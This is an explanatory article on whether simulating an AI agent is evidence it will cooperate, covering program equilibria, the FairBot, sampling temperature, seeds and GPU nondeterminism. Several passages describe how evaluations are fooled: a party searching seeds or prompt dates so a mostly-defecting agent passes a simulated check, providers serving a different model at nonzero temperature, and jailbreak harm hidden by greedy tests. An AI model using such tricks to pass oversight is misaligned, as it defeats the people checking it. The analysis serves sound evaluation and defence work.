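# Sampled simulation as evidence that an AI system will cooperate: randomness, nondeterministic inference and rare defection

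## What does it mean to cooperate because a simulation cooperated?

Simulation-based cooperation is a way for two computer programs to cooperate when each could gain by cheating the other. Before acting, each program runs a copy of the other and cooperates only if that copy cooperated. The idea comes from a small literature in game theory on players who can read and run each other's source code. Unlike human players, AI systems can do this, at least in principle, since anyone who has a complete copy of a system can run it and watch the result.

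A language model's output is partly random, so the same model in the same situation may cooperate on one run and defect on the next. A simulated run that ends in cooperation is therefore only evidence about the real run. How strong that evidence is depends on where the randomness comes from and how many simulations the other party can run.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who developed much of the theory of programs that simulate each other, described a version with dollar payoffs in an interview with Filan on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating, and taking counts as defecting. Each player cares only about their own money, and taking leaves a player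 $1 better off whatever the other does. So both take and get $1 each, although if both had given, each would have received $3. The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet only once and neither can punish the other later.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here.

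A program game keeps these payoffs, but each player now submits a computer program. Each program receives the other program's source code as input, may read it or run it, and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A Nash equilibrium among the submitted programs is called a program equilibrium.

This small change makes cooperation possible. A program can compare the opponent's code with its own, cooperate if the two are identical, and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 with first demonstrating this; Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program.

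The same trick can also sustain unequal arrangements. Two players could agree on a pair of programs, one that always cooperates and one that cooperates only 60% of the time. Each program defects against any code other than its agreed partner. The player who always cooperates averages $1.80, which is still more than the $1 from mutual defection, and so accepts the arrangement.

The weakness is that the programs must match character for character. An extra space breaks the match, and so does writing the same rule in a different form, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the program. The two versions defect against each other, even though each was built to cooperate. Two companies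 that deploy the same language model with different instructions would have this problem immediately.

Looser checks on a program's text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which many entries scanned the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway. It seems better to respond to what the other program does than to how its author wrote it.

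Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, whereas simulation only requires running it.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

The obvious simulating program runs its opponent and copies what the opponent does. This works well against many programs, but the program never finishes against a copy of itself, because the first copy runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

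Simulation gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if the simulated situation resembles the real one, including the part where the agent gets to simulate. Cutting the chain short by letting the simulated programs act without simulating anyone removes that resemblance. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a version of this in which two rational agents watch a single simulation of their own encounter and then play the real game. An agent that has watched a simulation can infer that it is in the real game, where its choice can no longer influence what the other agent saw. It therefore defects, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

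Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps the full recursion and makes it stop at random. His program, now usually called the ε-grounded FairBot, is short enough to give whole:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(FairBot)
```

The top line takes the opponent's program as input. The FairBot's author picks a small number ε in advance, such as 0.01. With probability ε, the FairBot cooperates without examining the opponent. Otherwise it reaches the last line, which runs the opponent's program with the FairBot's own code as input and returns the resulting action.

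It matters that the last line passes in the FairBot itself. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an alternative that runs the opponent against a stand-in that always cooperates. A hostile opponent can detect the stand-in, cooperate with it, and defect against the program doing the testing.

Now let two FairBots with the same ε play each other. At every level of the recursion there is a chance ε that the chain ends there and a chance 1−ε that it goes one level deeper. The chance of reaching at least *k* nested simulations is (1−ε)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the chain ends with probability one. Adding up these chances over all *k* from 1 upwards gives the expected number of nested simulations:

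(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + … = (1−ε)/ε

For small ε, the average number of nested simulations is about 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the average is 99, and the chain runs past 500 levels less than 1% of the time.

The chain ends only when a copy runs the ε line, and that copy cooperates. The copy above it receives "cooperate" and returns "cooperate", and so on up to the top. Two FairBots therefore cooperate with certainty, even though each one cooperates unprompted only 1% of the time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε line corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a hypothetical round.

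What does an opponent gain by defecting against a FairBot? Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability *q* whenever it faces one. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)*q*. In the dollar version of the game, the opponent collects $3 whenever the FairBot cooperates and $1 whenever it defects itself, so its expected payoff is

3[ε + (1−ε)*q*] + (1−*q*) = 1 + 3ε + (2−3ε)*q*

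If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with *q*, so its best option is to always cooperate and collect $3. This is why, in Oesterheld's note, two FairBots form an equilibrium for values of ε up to 2/3 (at least one of the two values must be above zero, or the recursion never ends). A program that always defects gets $1.03 when ε is 0.01 and $1.30 when ε is 0.1.

So a larger ε makes the program cooperate with defectors more often, and a smaller one requires more computation. The computation hardly matters for a three-line program, and Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could skip most of it by sampling the recursion depth directly. It matters more if every level means running a large model from start to finish. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also describes an opponent that would return cooperation but simulates for at most one second and defects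 if time runs out. Against a FairBot with a long chain of simulations, such a program may defect even though its author had no hostile intent. With more than two players, a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, multiplies its calls faster than a small ε can end them.

Filan raised a different complaint, that the FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could have defected and taken $4. It checks whether the other program cooperates, but not whether that cooperation depends on its own. Oesterheld was not sure this is much of a loss, because a player might randomise over a series of programs: one that always cooperates, one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. Anyone who meets the unconditional cooperator may then be inside a simulation run by the next program in the series, where defecting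 would be costly. This seems right if a strategic player wrote the opponent, but Filan's complaint stands if the opponent is just a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it.

In return, the FairBot cooperates with a wide range of programs. Oesterheld proves that it cooperates with several of the proof-based programs, in one case after a small adjustment, even though they work on quite different principles. The copy-only program defects against all of these proof-based programs.

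NicerBot, a predecessor of the FairBot, appeared in online forum discussions. It has the same ε line, but instead of running its opponent once, as the FairBot does, it asks an oracle (a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs do) for the *probability* that the opponent cooperates, and then cooperates with that same probability. Against a copy of itself, its chance *p* of cooperating must satisfy *p* = ε + (1−ε)*p*, and the only solution is *p* = 1. A version without the oracle appeared in a forum comment in 2013. NicerBot and the FairBot cooperate equally often against any given opponent, but NicerBot uses the opponent's actual probability of cooperating, while the FairBot uses a single sampled action.

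### Language models as programs

Most of this theory is older than large language models, and it may not be obvious that it covers them. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and separate code uses a random number to pick one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* suggests that one can still treat such a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt, and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens.

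The list is complete once it includes the random numbers themselves. In the program games of Cooper and colleagues, every program is deterministic and receives any randomness it uses as an extra input, a long sequence of random numbers. Oesterheld rewrites the FairBot in the same way. For ε = 1/1024, the program reads the first ten bits of a random string and cooperates at once if all ten are zero. Once the strings that both programs read are fixed, nothing in the game is random. The same should be true of a language model, provided that its computation gives the same result each time.

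A *policy* is a model with fixed weights, prompt and sampling settings. To carry out the FairBot's last line on a policy, the simulating party puts the policy in the relevant situation, with the other party's code or a description of it in the prompt, lets the model write until it commits to an action, and records the action. One such run is a *rollout*. A policy's *defection rate* is the probability that it defects in a given situation under given sampling settings. For the simulation to be useful, the simulating party needs the model's weights, or access to a service that runs them, and the prompt and settings that the real agent will have.

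Language models can also write the programs that play program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write Python programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a spatial coin-collecting game, with each program able to read its opponent's code. They first tested whether models understand such code by having them predict whether each of 239 strategies from a public library would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of those tested, was right 88% of the time with the class names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Across models, accuracy was significantly lower on programs that use randomness.

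Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write, inspect and rewrite programs over ten rounds. They told some agents to cooperate, some to deceive, and some simply to maximise their payoff. When they modelled long-run competition between these types, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one, while in the coin game the payoff-maximisers took over.

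The study is decent evidence that models can now play program games, and its accuracy figures probably understate what is possible, because stronger models have appeared since. But the players read Python, a few dozen lines of logic that a careful person could also follow. Nobody in the study read or simulated the neural network that wrote the code. If the network itself is the player, the other party has no short program to inspect and has to run the network instead.

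### What a single simulated run reveals

"Simulating the other player" can mean several things, and the theory often assumes a kind that is more informative than running a model once. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. In both, Bob sends a robot to play a game on his behalf, and Alice can pay to analyse the robot beforehand. Under *pure-strategy simulation* she learns the action the robot will actually take, while under *mixed-strategy simulation* she learns only the probability of each action. Alice can apply either kind to the same robot.

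They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob's robot has an internal random number generator and plays each move a third of the time. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns the robot's next move and wins every game. Mixed-strategy simulation gives her only the probabilities, which don't help her. The two kinds of simulation give the same result if Bob instead picks at random among three robots that each always play one move, because the robot he sends is then deterministic. Kovařík and colleagues also find trust games in which pure-strategy simulation makes both players better off but mixed-strategy simulation does not.

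A rollout normally gives Alice neither. She runs a copy of the robot, the copy generates its own random numbers, and it plays rock. This is one draw from the robot's probabilities, and the real robot will make a fresh one. If Alice answers the simulated rock with paper, she wins a third of the time, the same as if she had guessed. From one draw, she cannot tell whether the robot always plays rock or plays it only occasionally.

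If the real run uses the same random numbers as the simulated one and the computation repeats exactly, the rollout produces the robot's real action, so Alice has pure-strategy simulation. If she instead collects many independent rollouts, the frequencies of the sampled actions approach the robot's probabilities, and she comes close to mixed-strategy simulation.

A policy that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma might defect in one run in a thousand, with nothing in the situation to indicate which one. It may be a trustworthy partner for most purposes, but in ten thousand encounters a day it would still defect about ten times.

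Pure-strategy simulation would identify exactly those ten encounters, while mixed-strategy simulation would reveal the defection rate of one in a thousand but not which encounters to avoid. A single rollout shows cooperation 99.9% of the time. After a cooperative rollout, the policy still has a one in a thousand chance of defecting in the real encounter, because the two draws are independent.

In a million encounters, each preceded by one fresh rollout, the policy defects about 1,000 times, and about 999 of those defections follow a rollout in which it cooperated. It also defects in about 1,000 of the rollouts, but goes on to cooperate in nearly all of the encounters that follow them. A FairBot with a negligible ε that copies each rollout would therefore defect about as often as the policy does, but nearly always in encounters where the policy cooperates.

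## How do temperature and random seeds decide which action a model takes?

For every possible token, a language model's network computes a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Sampling code converts the logits into probabilities and draws each token from them. Whoever runs the model controls this code and sets its temperature, its cutoffs for unlikely tokens and often its random seed. Changing these settings can change how often a policy defects, even though the network's weights stay the same.

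### From logits to an action

The code first converts the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If token *i* has logit ℓ_*i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

p_*i* = exp(ℓ_*i*/T) / Σ_*j* exp(ℓ_*j*/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small *T* widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the most likely token, while a large *T* makes the probabilities more even. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so inference programs instead take the most likely token without drawing at random, which is called greedy decoding.

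Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed *p*, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1.

The simplest way to draw a token is inverse transform sampling. The code divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each with a length equal to the token's probability. It then picks a random point on the line and outputs the token whose segment contains that point. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the random point to a dart. The dart carries no information about language, because the model only sets the lengths of the segments.

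Now suppose that a policy answers with a single token, either "cooperate" (C) or "defect" (D). Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds of defection:

p_D / p_C = exp((ℓ_D − ℓ_C)/T) = [exp(ℓ_D − ℓ_C)]^(1/T)

The expression in square brackets is the odds at *T* = 1, and sampling at temperature *T* raises those odds to the power 1/*T*. A policy that defects once in a thousand runs at *T* = 1 has odds of 1/999. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, to about one in a million. Raising it to 2 takes their square root, about 0.032, which corresponds to a defection rate of about 0.03.

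| Sampling setting | Defection rate | Expected defections in a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.00005 | 52 |
| T = 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| T = 2 | 0.03 | 30,700 |
| T = 1 with top-p of 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because "cooperate" has a probability of 0.999, which already exceeds 0.95, so the code discards "defect" before the draw.

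A simulation at another temperature therefore tests another policy. Suppose Alice simulates Bob's robot at *T* = 0.5, but the real robot runs at *T* = 1. If she runs 10,000 simulations, there is about a 1% chance that any of them ends in defection, but the real robot will defect about ten times in 10,000 encounters.

In this simple case, Alice could correct for the difference. If she has the weights, she doesn't need to sample, because a single pass through the network gives her both logits, and the softmax converts them into the exact defection rate at any temperature. This is mixed-strategy simulation and takes only one token's worth of computation, but few useful agents act after writing only one token.

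### Long tasks and free-form reasoning

An agent that negotiates a contract or manages a shared budget may take hundreds of steps, and any of them could harm its partner. Let *s* be the chance of such a slip at each step, and suppose for now that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one slip in *n* steps is

1 − (1−*s*)^*n*

With a slip rate of 0.0001 per step, the chance of at least one slip is about 9.5% over 1,000 steps. A simulation that stops after 100 steps would contain a slip only about 1% of the time, so Alice has to simulate the whole task to see the real risk.

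Temperature matters even more here. If each slip is a choice between two tokens, as in the example above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a slip over 1,000 steps from 9.5% to about 0.001%. Raising it to 2 makes a slip almost certain.

Real slips are unlikely to be independent. An agent that wrongly concludes its partner is cheating may defect at every later step. For a given average slip rate, this clustering means fewer tasks contain a slip, but those that do go worse. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it, in which case the formula overstates the harm.

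Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the probability of the final token then depends on everything written so far. After a page of argument for cooperating, the model may give "cooperate" a probability of 0.9999. That probability applies only given that page, and on another run the model might have argued for defecting instead.

To calculate the defection rate exactly, Alice would have to multiply together the token probabilities in each text that ends in defection, then add up the results for all such texts. There are far too many to list, so in practice she has to run the policy many times and count how often it defects.

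Temperature also becomes harder to reason about, because lowering it can make a policy defect more often as well as less. Suppose a policy can begin its reasoning with any of eight words. One has probability 0.3 and always leads to defection. The other seven each have probability 0.1 and always lead to cooperation. The policy defects 30% of the time at *T* = 1, 56% at *T* = 0.5 and 20% at *T* = 2. Under greedy decoding it always defects, because greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, which may not lead to the most likely action.

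### The dispute over greedy evaluation

Many evaluations nevertheless record one greedy answer for each prompt, mainly for repeatability. A second evaluator can run the same test and expect the same answer, and a developer can see whether a software update changed anything.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking that a provider runs the model it advertises. It notes another advantage of greedy decoding, which is that a checker can recompute the answer without knowing the provider's random seed. But it also warns that a dishonest provider could run the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero and use a cheaper one for everything else. Similarly, a developer who expects other parties to simulate its agent greedily could run a cooperative model at temperature zero and a less cooperative one otherwise.

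*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making determinism the norm. It responds to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had treated variation in a model's output as a bug and shown how to remove much of that variation. The paper treats a language model as a probability distribution over answers, and argues that looking at a single greedy answer hides much of what the model can do and much of the harm it might cause.

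Their first experiment used four language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, in the original wording and in several reworded versions. They gave the tasks to 17 models and compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten samples, drawn at *T* = 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Anthropic's Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy on the reworded tasks with the vote, and 79% to 82% with the greedy answer.

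They also asked models to write summaries that met length, content and style requirements. Searching among eight samples raised the success rate of Mixtral-8×22B, a large open-weight model, from 49% to 68%. For the much smaller Phi-2, the rate rose only from 30% to 35%. On reasoning problems, they report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill got 67% right with greedy decoding and 82% with 16 samples. They also describe "brittle successes", where the greedy answer is right but fewer than 30% of the samples are. A brittle success corresponds to a policy that cooperates under greedy decoding and defects in most sampled runs.

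The part of Joshi and colleagues' study most relevant to defection concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. They compare how often the greedy answer is harmful with how often at least one of eight sampled answers is harmful.

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of eight samples harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% |
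| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

On these figures, greedy decoding misses the largest share of risk in the models that look safest under it. It misses 89% of the risk for DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

Joshi and colleagues describe the values in their reasoning and jailbreak tables as simulated, so they are better read as an illustration than as measurements of these models. The comparison is also uneven because it sets one greedy answer against eight sampled ones. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 32% chance of harm over eight answers would mean about 4.7% per answer, which is lower than the 6% for greedy decoding. The risk per answer would be higher if a few prompts accounted for most of it. Counting any harmful answer out of eight makes sense for an attacker who can keep regenerating answers, but it is less informative about an agent that acts once.

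The basic argument doesn't depend on the numbers. If the greedy answer is harmless and each sampled answer has a chance *q* of being harmful, a greedy test will show no risk, but *k* samples will include at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1−*q*)^*k*, which is about 15% for *q* = 0.01 and *k* = 16. This is the formula for slips over a long task, with samples in place of steps. Likewise, in the single-token case, a policy that cooperates only 51% of the time always cooperates under greedy decoding.

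Which side is right seems to depend on how the real agent will run. If it samples at *T* = 1, a greedy simulation can miss nearly all of its defections. If it decodes greedily, a greedy simulation is the right test, and sampling at *T* = 1 would produce defections that can't happen in the real run. Joshi and colleagues accept that some uses need determinism, such as software testing and forensic replay. Cooperation might be another, because a party that wants others to trust its agent could promise to run it greedily.

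That promise could make the agent worse at its job, if the figures on reasoning are even roughly right. It also fixes the agent's choice to cooperate or defect only for one exact prompt, and a slightly different prompt may get the opposite action. Over thousands of differently worded encounters, a greedy policy can still defect occasionally, and a test on one prompt won't show how often.

### What a seed fixes

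Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, the sampling code receives the same numbers in the same order.

How those numbers become tokens depends on the sampling method. Inverse transform sampling has to add up probabilities across the vocabulary, which is awkward on graphics processors that do many calculations in parallel. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern inference engines use the Gumbel-max method instead. The code generates a separate random number *G* for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

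chosen token = the *i* with the largest ℓ_*i* + T·G_*i*

Each *G* equals −log(−log *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the noise disappears and the method becomes greedy decoding.

It isn't obvious that this odd recipe gives the softmax probabilities, but *CertMark* (2026) includes a proof. Picking the highest total is the same as picking the token with the smallest value of −log(*u*)/p. This value behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random at an average rate of p, and the token whose alarm rings first wins. The chance that token *i* rings first is

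∫₀^∞ p_*i* e^(−p_*i* s) × Π_{*j*≠*i*} e^(−p_*j* s) ds = p_*i* ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) ds = p_*i*

The first factor covers token *i*'s alarm ringing at time *s*, and the product covers all the other alarms not having rung yet. The exponents add up to −*s* because the probabilities add up to 1. A token that top-p has removed has probability zero, so its alarm never rings.

In the two-action example at *T* = 1, the logit for "cooperate" is about 6.9 higher than the logit for "defect". The policy defects when the noise on "defect" exceeds the noise on "cooperate" by more than this gap, which happens for one seed in a thousand. At *T* = 2, the noise only has to differ by half as much. So every seed that produces defection at *T* = 1 also does so at *T* = 2, along with about 30 times as many others.

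The Gumbel-max method also explains why two slightly different models usually choose the same token when they share a seed. Both receive the same noise, so they choose different tokens only if their logits differ enough to change which token wins. Suppose a policy defects at a rate of 0.001 and its updated version at 0.0012. With a shared seed, the updated version defects whenever the old one does, and the two disagree for only one seed in 5,000. With separate seeds, they disagree about once in 450 runs, and knowing that one defected is almost no help in predicting whether the other did. A shared seed therefore makes the simulated defections fall in the same encounters as the real ones, which matters a lot when defection is rare.

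Karvonen and colleagues measured this kind of agreement for three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts at *T* = 1. They fed each answer back into a reference copy of the model and checked at each position whether the copy would have chosen the same next token, given the same seed and preceding text.

When the unaltered model ran on various hardware and software, 95% to 100% of tokens matched. Storing the weights as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the match to about 97%, and 4-bit weights reduced it to 92% or 93%. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, presumably because one token often has nearly all the probability and is chosen whatever the seed.

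If two models sampled with the same noise match on 92% of tokens, and the mismatches are independent, the chance that 50 tokens in a row all match is about 1.5%. After the first mismatch, the models are continuing different texts, so the shared noise no longer keeps their outputs aligned, though they may still reach the same action. Even an unchanged model with a fixed seed can produce different text on different runs, because the computation of its logits varies slightly. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that this variation noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but has much less effect on those near 0 or 1.

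Alice could also fix the noise to find out how Bob's robot would have responded to a different offer. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that uses this method to generate alternative versions of student writing. The system records the noise behind a piece of text, changes the model's input and then replays the same noise on the new logits.

### What providers promise about seeds

A seed is useful to another party only if that party can set it and knows how the sampling code uses it. Open-source software makes this fairly easy. For example, vLLM, a widely used inference engine, accepts a seed with each request, and anyone can read its sampling code. But some systems built on Hugging Face's library use a different method, inverse transform sampling, so the same seed produces different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models agree on one sampling method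 and let customers set the seed.

According to documentation that Joshi and colleagues consulted in November 2025, OpenAI offered a seed parameter and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice when the system behind the model has changed. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output and warned that identical requests could still produce slightly different answers.

This may be good enough for a developer who wants fewer surprises in testing, but Alice needs something much stronger, since an occasional mismatch could be the defection she is worried about. The seed parameter also gives her no proof that Bob's real agent will use the seed she tested.

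### Who chooses the seed?

If Alice has a complete copy of Bob's robot, she can run it herself and choose the seeds. Often she won't have a copy, because Bob wants to keep the weights private. He may then run the simulation for her and show her the result and the seed, so that an auditor can check the result.

This lets Bob search for a seed that makes his robot cooperate. If the robot defects 99% of the time, he will find one after about 100 attempts on average. He can then show Alice that run. The run is genuine, and an auditor who repeats it with the same seed will see the robot cooperate, but it provides almost no evidence about what the robot would do with a different seed.

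If the real run is certain to use the same seed and repeat the simulation exactly, Bob gains nothing by searching for a seed, because Alice sees the action that the robot will actually take. Searching does help him if the real prompt will differ from the simulated one in a way he can predict, such as the date. He can then look for a seed with which the robot cooperates when the prompt has today's date and defects when it has tomorrow's.

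Knowing the seed can be a problem even if nobody chose it unfairly. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes a watermarking method in which a secret key and the preceding text together determine the noise for each token. The model always gives the same response to the same prompt and key, so anyone who has all three can work out the response in advance.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this kind of prediction is useful because Alice wants to know whether the robot will cooperate. In other situations, a policy needs to be unpredictable. For example, an agent might inspect one delivery in ten, chosen at random, to keep a supplier honest, but a supplier who knows the seed can predict which deliveries will be inspected and cheat on the others.

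The standard cryptographic remedy for the search problem is commit and reveal, which lets two parties who distrust each other produce a random number together. It relies on a hash function, which turns any number into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute. It is practically impossible to recover the number from the fingerprint or to find a second number with the same one.

1. Bob picks a large random number and sends Alice only its hash. This commits him to the number without showing it to her.
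2. Alice picks a random number of her own and sends it to Bob.
3. Bob reveals his number, and Alice checks that it matches the hash.
4. Both add the two numbers together, divide by an agreed number and use the remainder as the seed.

To see why this works, suppose that the agreed number is 10. If Bob committed to 7 and Alice sends 5, the sum is 12 and the seed is 2. Whatever Bob committed to, Alice's ten possible last digits lead to ten different seeds, so if she picks at random then every seed is equally likely. The same is true with the roles reversed. One honest party is therefore enough to make the seed random. (Real numbers in such a protocol would be enormous, since Alice could otherwise find Bob's number by hashing every possibility.)

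The protocol has two loopholes. First, Bob learns the seed before Alice does, so he can run his robot with it and, if he dislikes the result, claim that his connection failed. If the parties then start again, he can repeat this until he gets a seed he likes. Alice should therefore treat a refusal to reveal his number as a defection. Second, Bob could keep the agreed seed but try harmless-looking changes to the prompt until one produces the action he wants. To prevent this, he must commit to the robot's weights, prompt and sampling settings before he receives Alice's number.

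Commit and reveal still allows prediction, because both parties know the seed once Bob reveals his number. If the agent needs to be unpredictable, Bob can reveal his number after the agent has acted. The supplier then can't tell in advance which deliveries the agent will inspect, but can check afterwards that the choice followed from the agreed seed. However, this means only Bob can simulate the real run in advance.

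The parties can also use one joint seed to generate a long list of seeds, much as some program games let every program read the same random sequence. Bob might then have to run his robot once with each of the first 1,000 seeds and show Alice all the results. He can't leave out runs in which it defected, because she knows which seeds he had to use.

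## Why can identical runs differ even at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, yet the same model often answers the same prompt with different text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding errors in a model's logits depend on things the user can't see, such as how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

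Differences between identical runs weaken the main reason to use greedy decoding for simulation-based cooperation. If every run repeated exactly, a single run of Bob's robot would give Alice pure-strategy simulation, showing her the action it will actually take. Because rounding errors can make runs differ, she may see one action in the simulation and get another in the real encounter.

### Rounding and the order of addition

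Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The format covers huge and tiny numbers alike, but it keeps only the leading digits of each. As a result, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that grouping the terms differently can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

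(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Writing 0.1 + 1e20 exactly takes 22 digits, but the computer keeps about 16, so it rounds the sum to 1e20 and the subtraction leaves zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Language models rarely mix such extreme numbers, but they usually run in a much coarser format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number,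 both orders give the same answer.

### How server load changes the order

A model computes its logits through many long sums. Multiplying two matrices, for example, means adding thousands of products for each entry in the result. On a graphics processor (GPU), a small program called a kernel divides this work among the chip's cores.

To save time, a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum alone. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between cores. For a sum of 100 terms, five cores might each add 20 terms, and the kernel then adds the five subtotals. The exact answer is the same either way, but the rounding happens in different places, so the last digits can differ.

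The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Bob's robot might share a batch with three other requests at night and thirty at noon, and its logits could differ slightly even though its prompt is the same. This is because the kernels lack batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result depends on how many others the server processes with it, although no information leaks from those other requests.

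Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a few lines of code. The code multiplies the first row of a large matrix by another matrix, then multiplies all 2,048 rows at once and takes the first row of the result. The two answers should be equal, but they differ by as much as 1,669. Each number in them is a sum of 4,096 products, which can each be as large as a million. Running the code again on the same machine gives the same difference.

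That last detail counts against the usual explanation, that concurrent threads cause the differences. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which core finished first. These "atomic adds" do make some programs unrepeatable, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that generating text with a language model typically involves none, because programmers have found ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order with little loss of speed. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical, bit for bit.

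So a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers. An individual user sees variation because other users' requests keep changing. The same problem can arise on CPUs and on Google's TPU chips. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind another widely used inference engine, accepts this explanation.

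Yuan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues still attribute the varying order to thread scheduling, but the evidence seems to favour Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test text alone twice before running it in a batch. The two solo runs always chose the same tokens, while batching changed some choices. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 also produced exactly the same error statistics, which would be unlikely if the errors came from a race between threads but makes sense if the kernel uses the same order of addition for all three sizes.

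Alice's repeated simulations under the same conditions therefore aren't independent draws. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of greedy decoding on one prompt with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model produced the same text when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128, but in a batch of eight copies the text changed at token 58. If Alice tests Bob's robot on an idle machine, it could cooperate ten thousand times in a row and might still defect whenever it shares a server with seven other requests.

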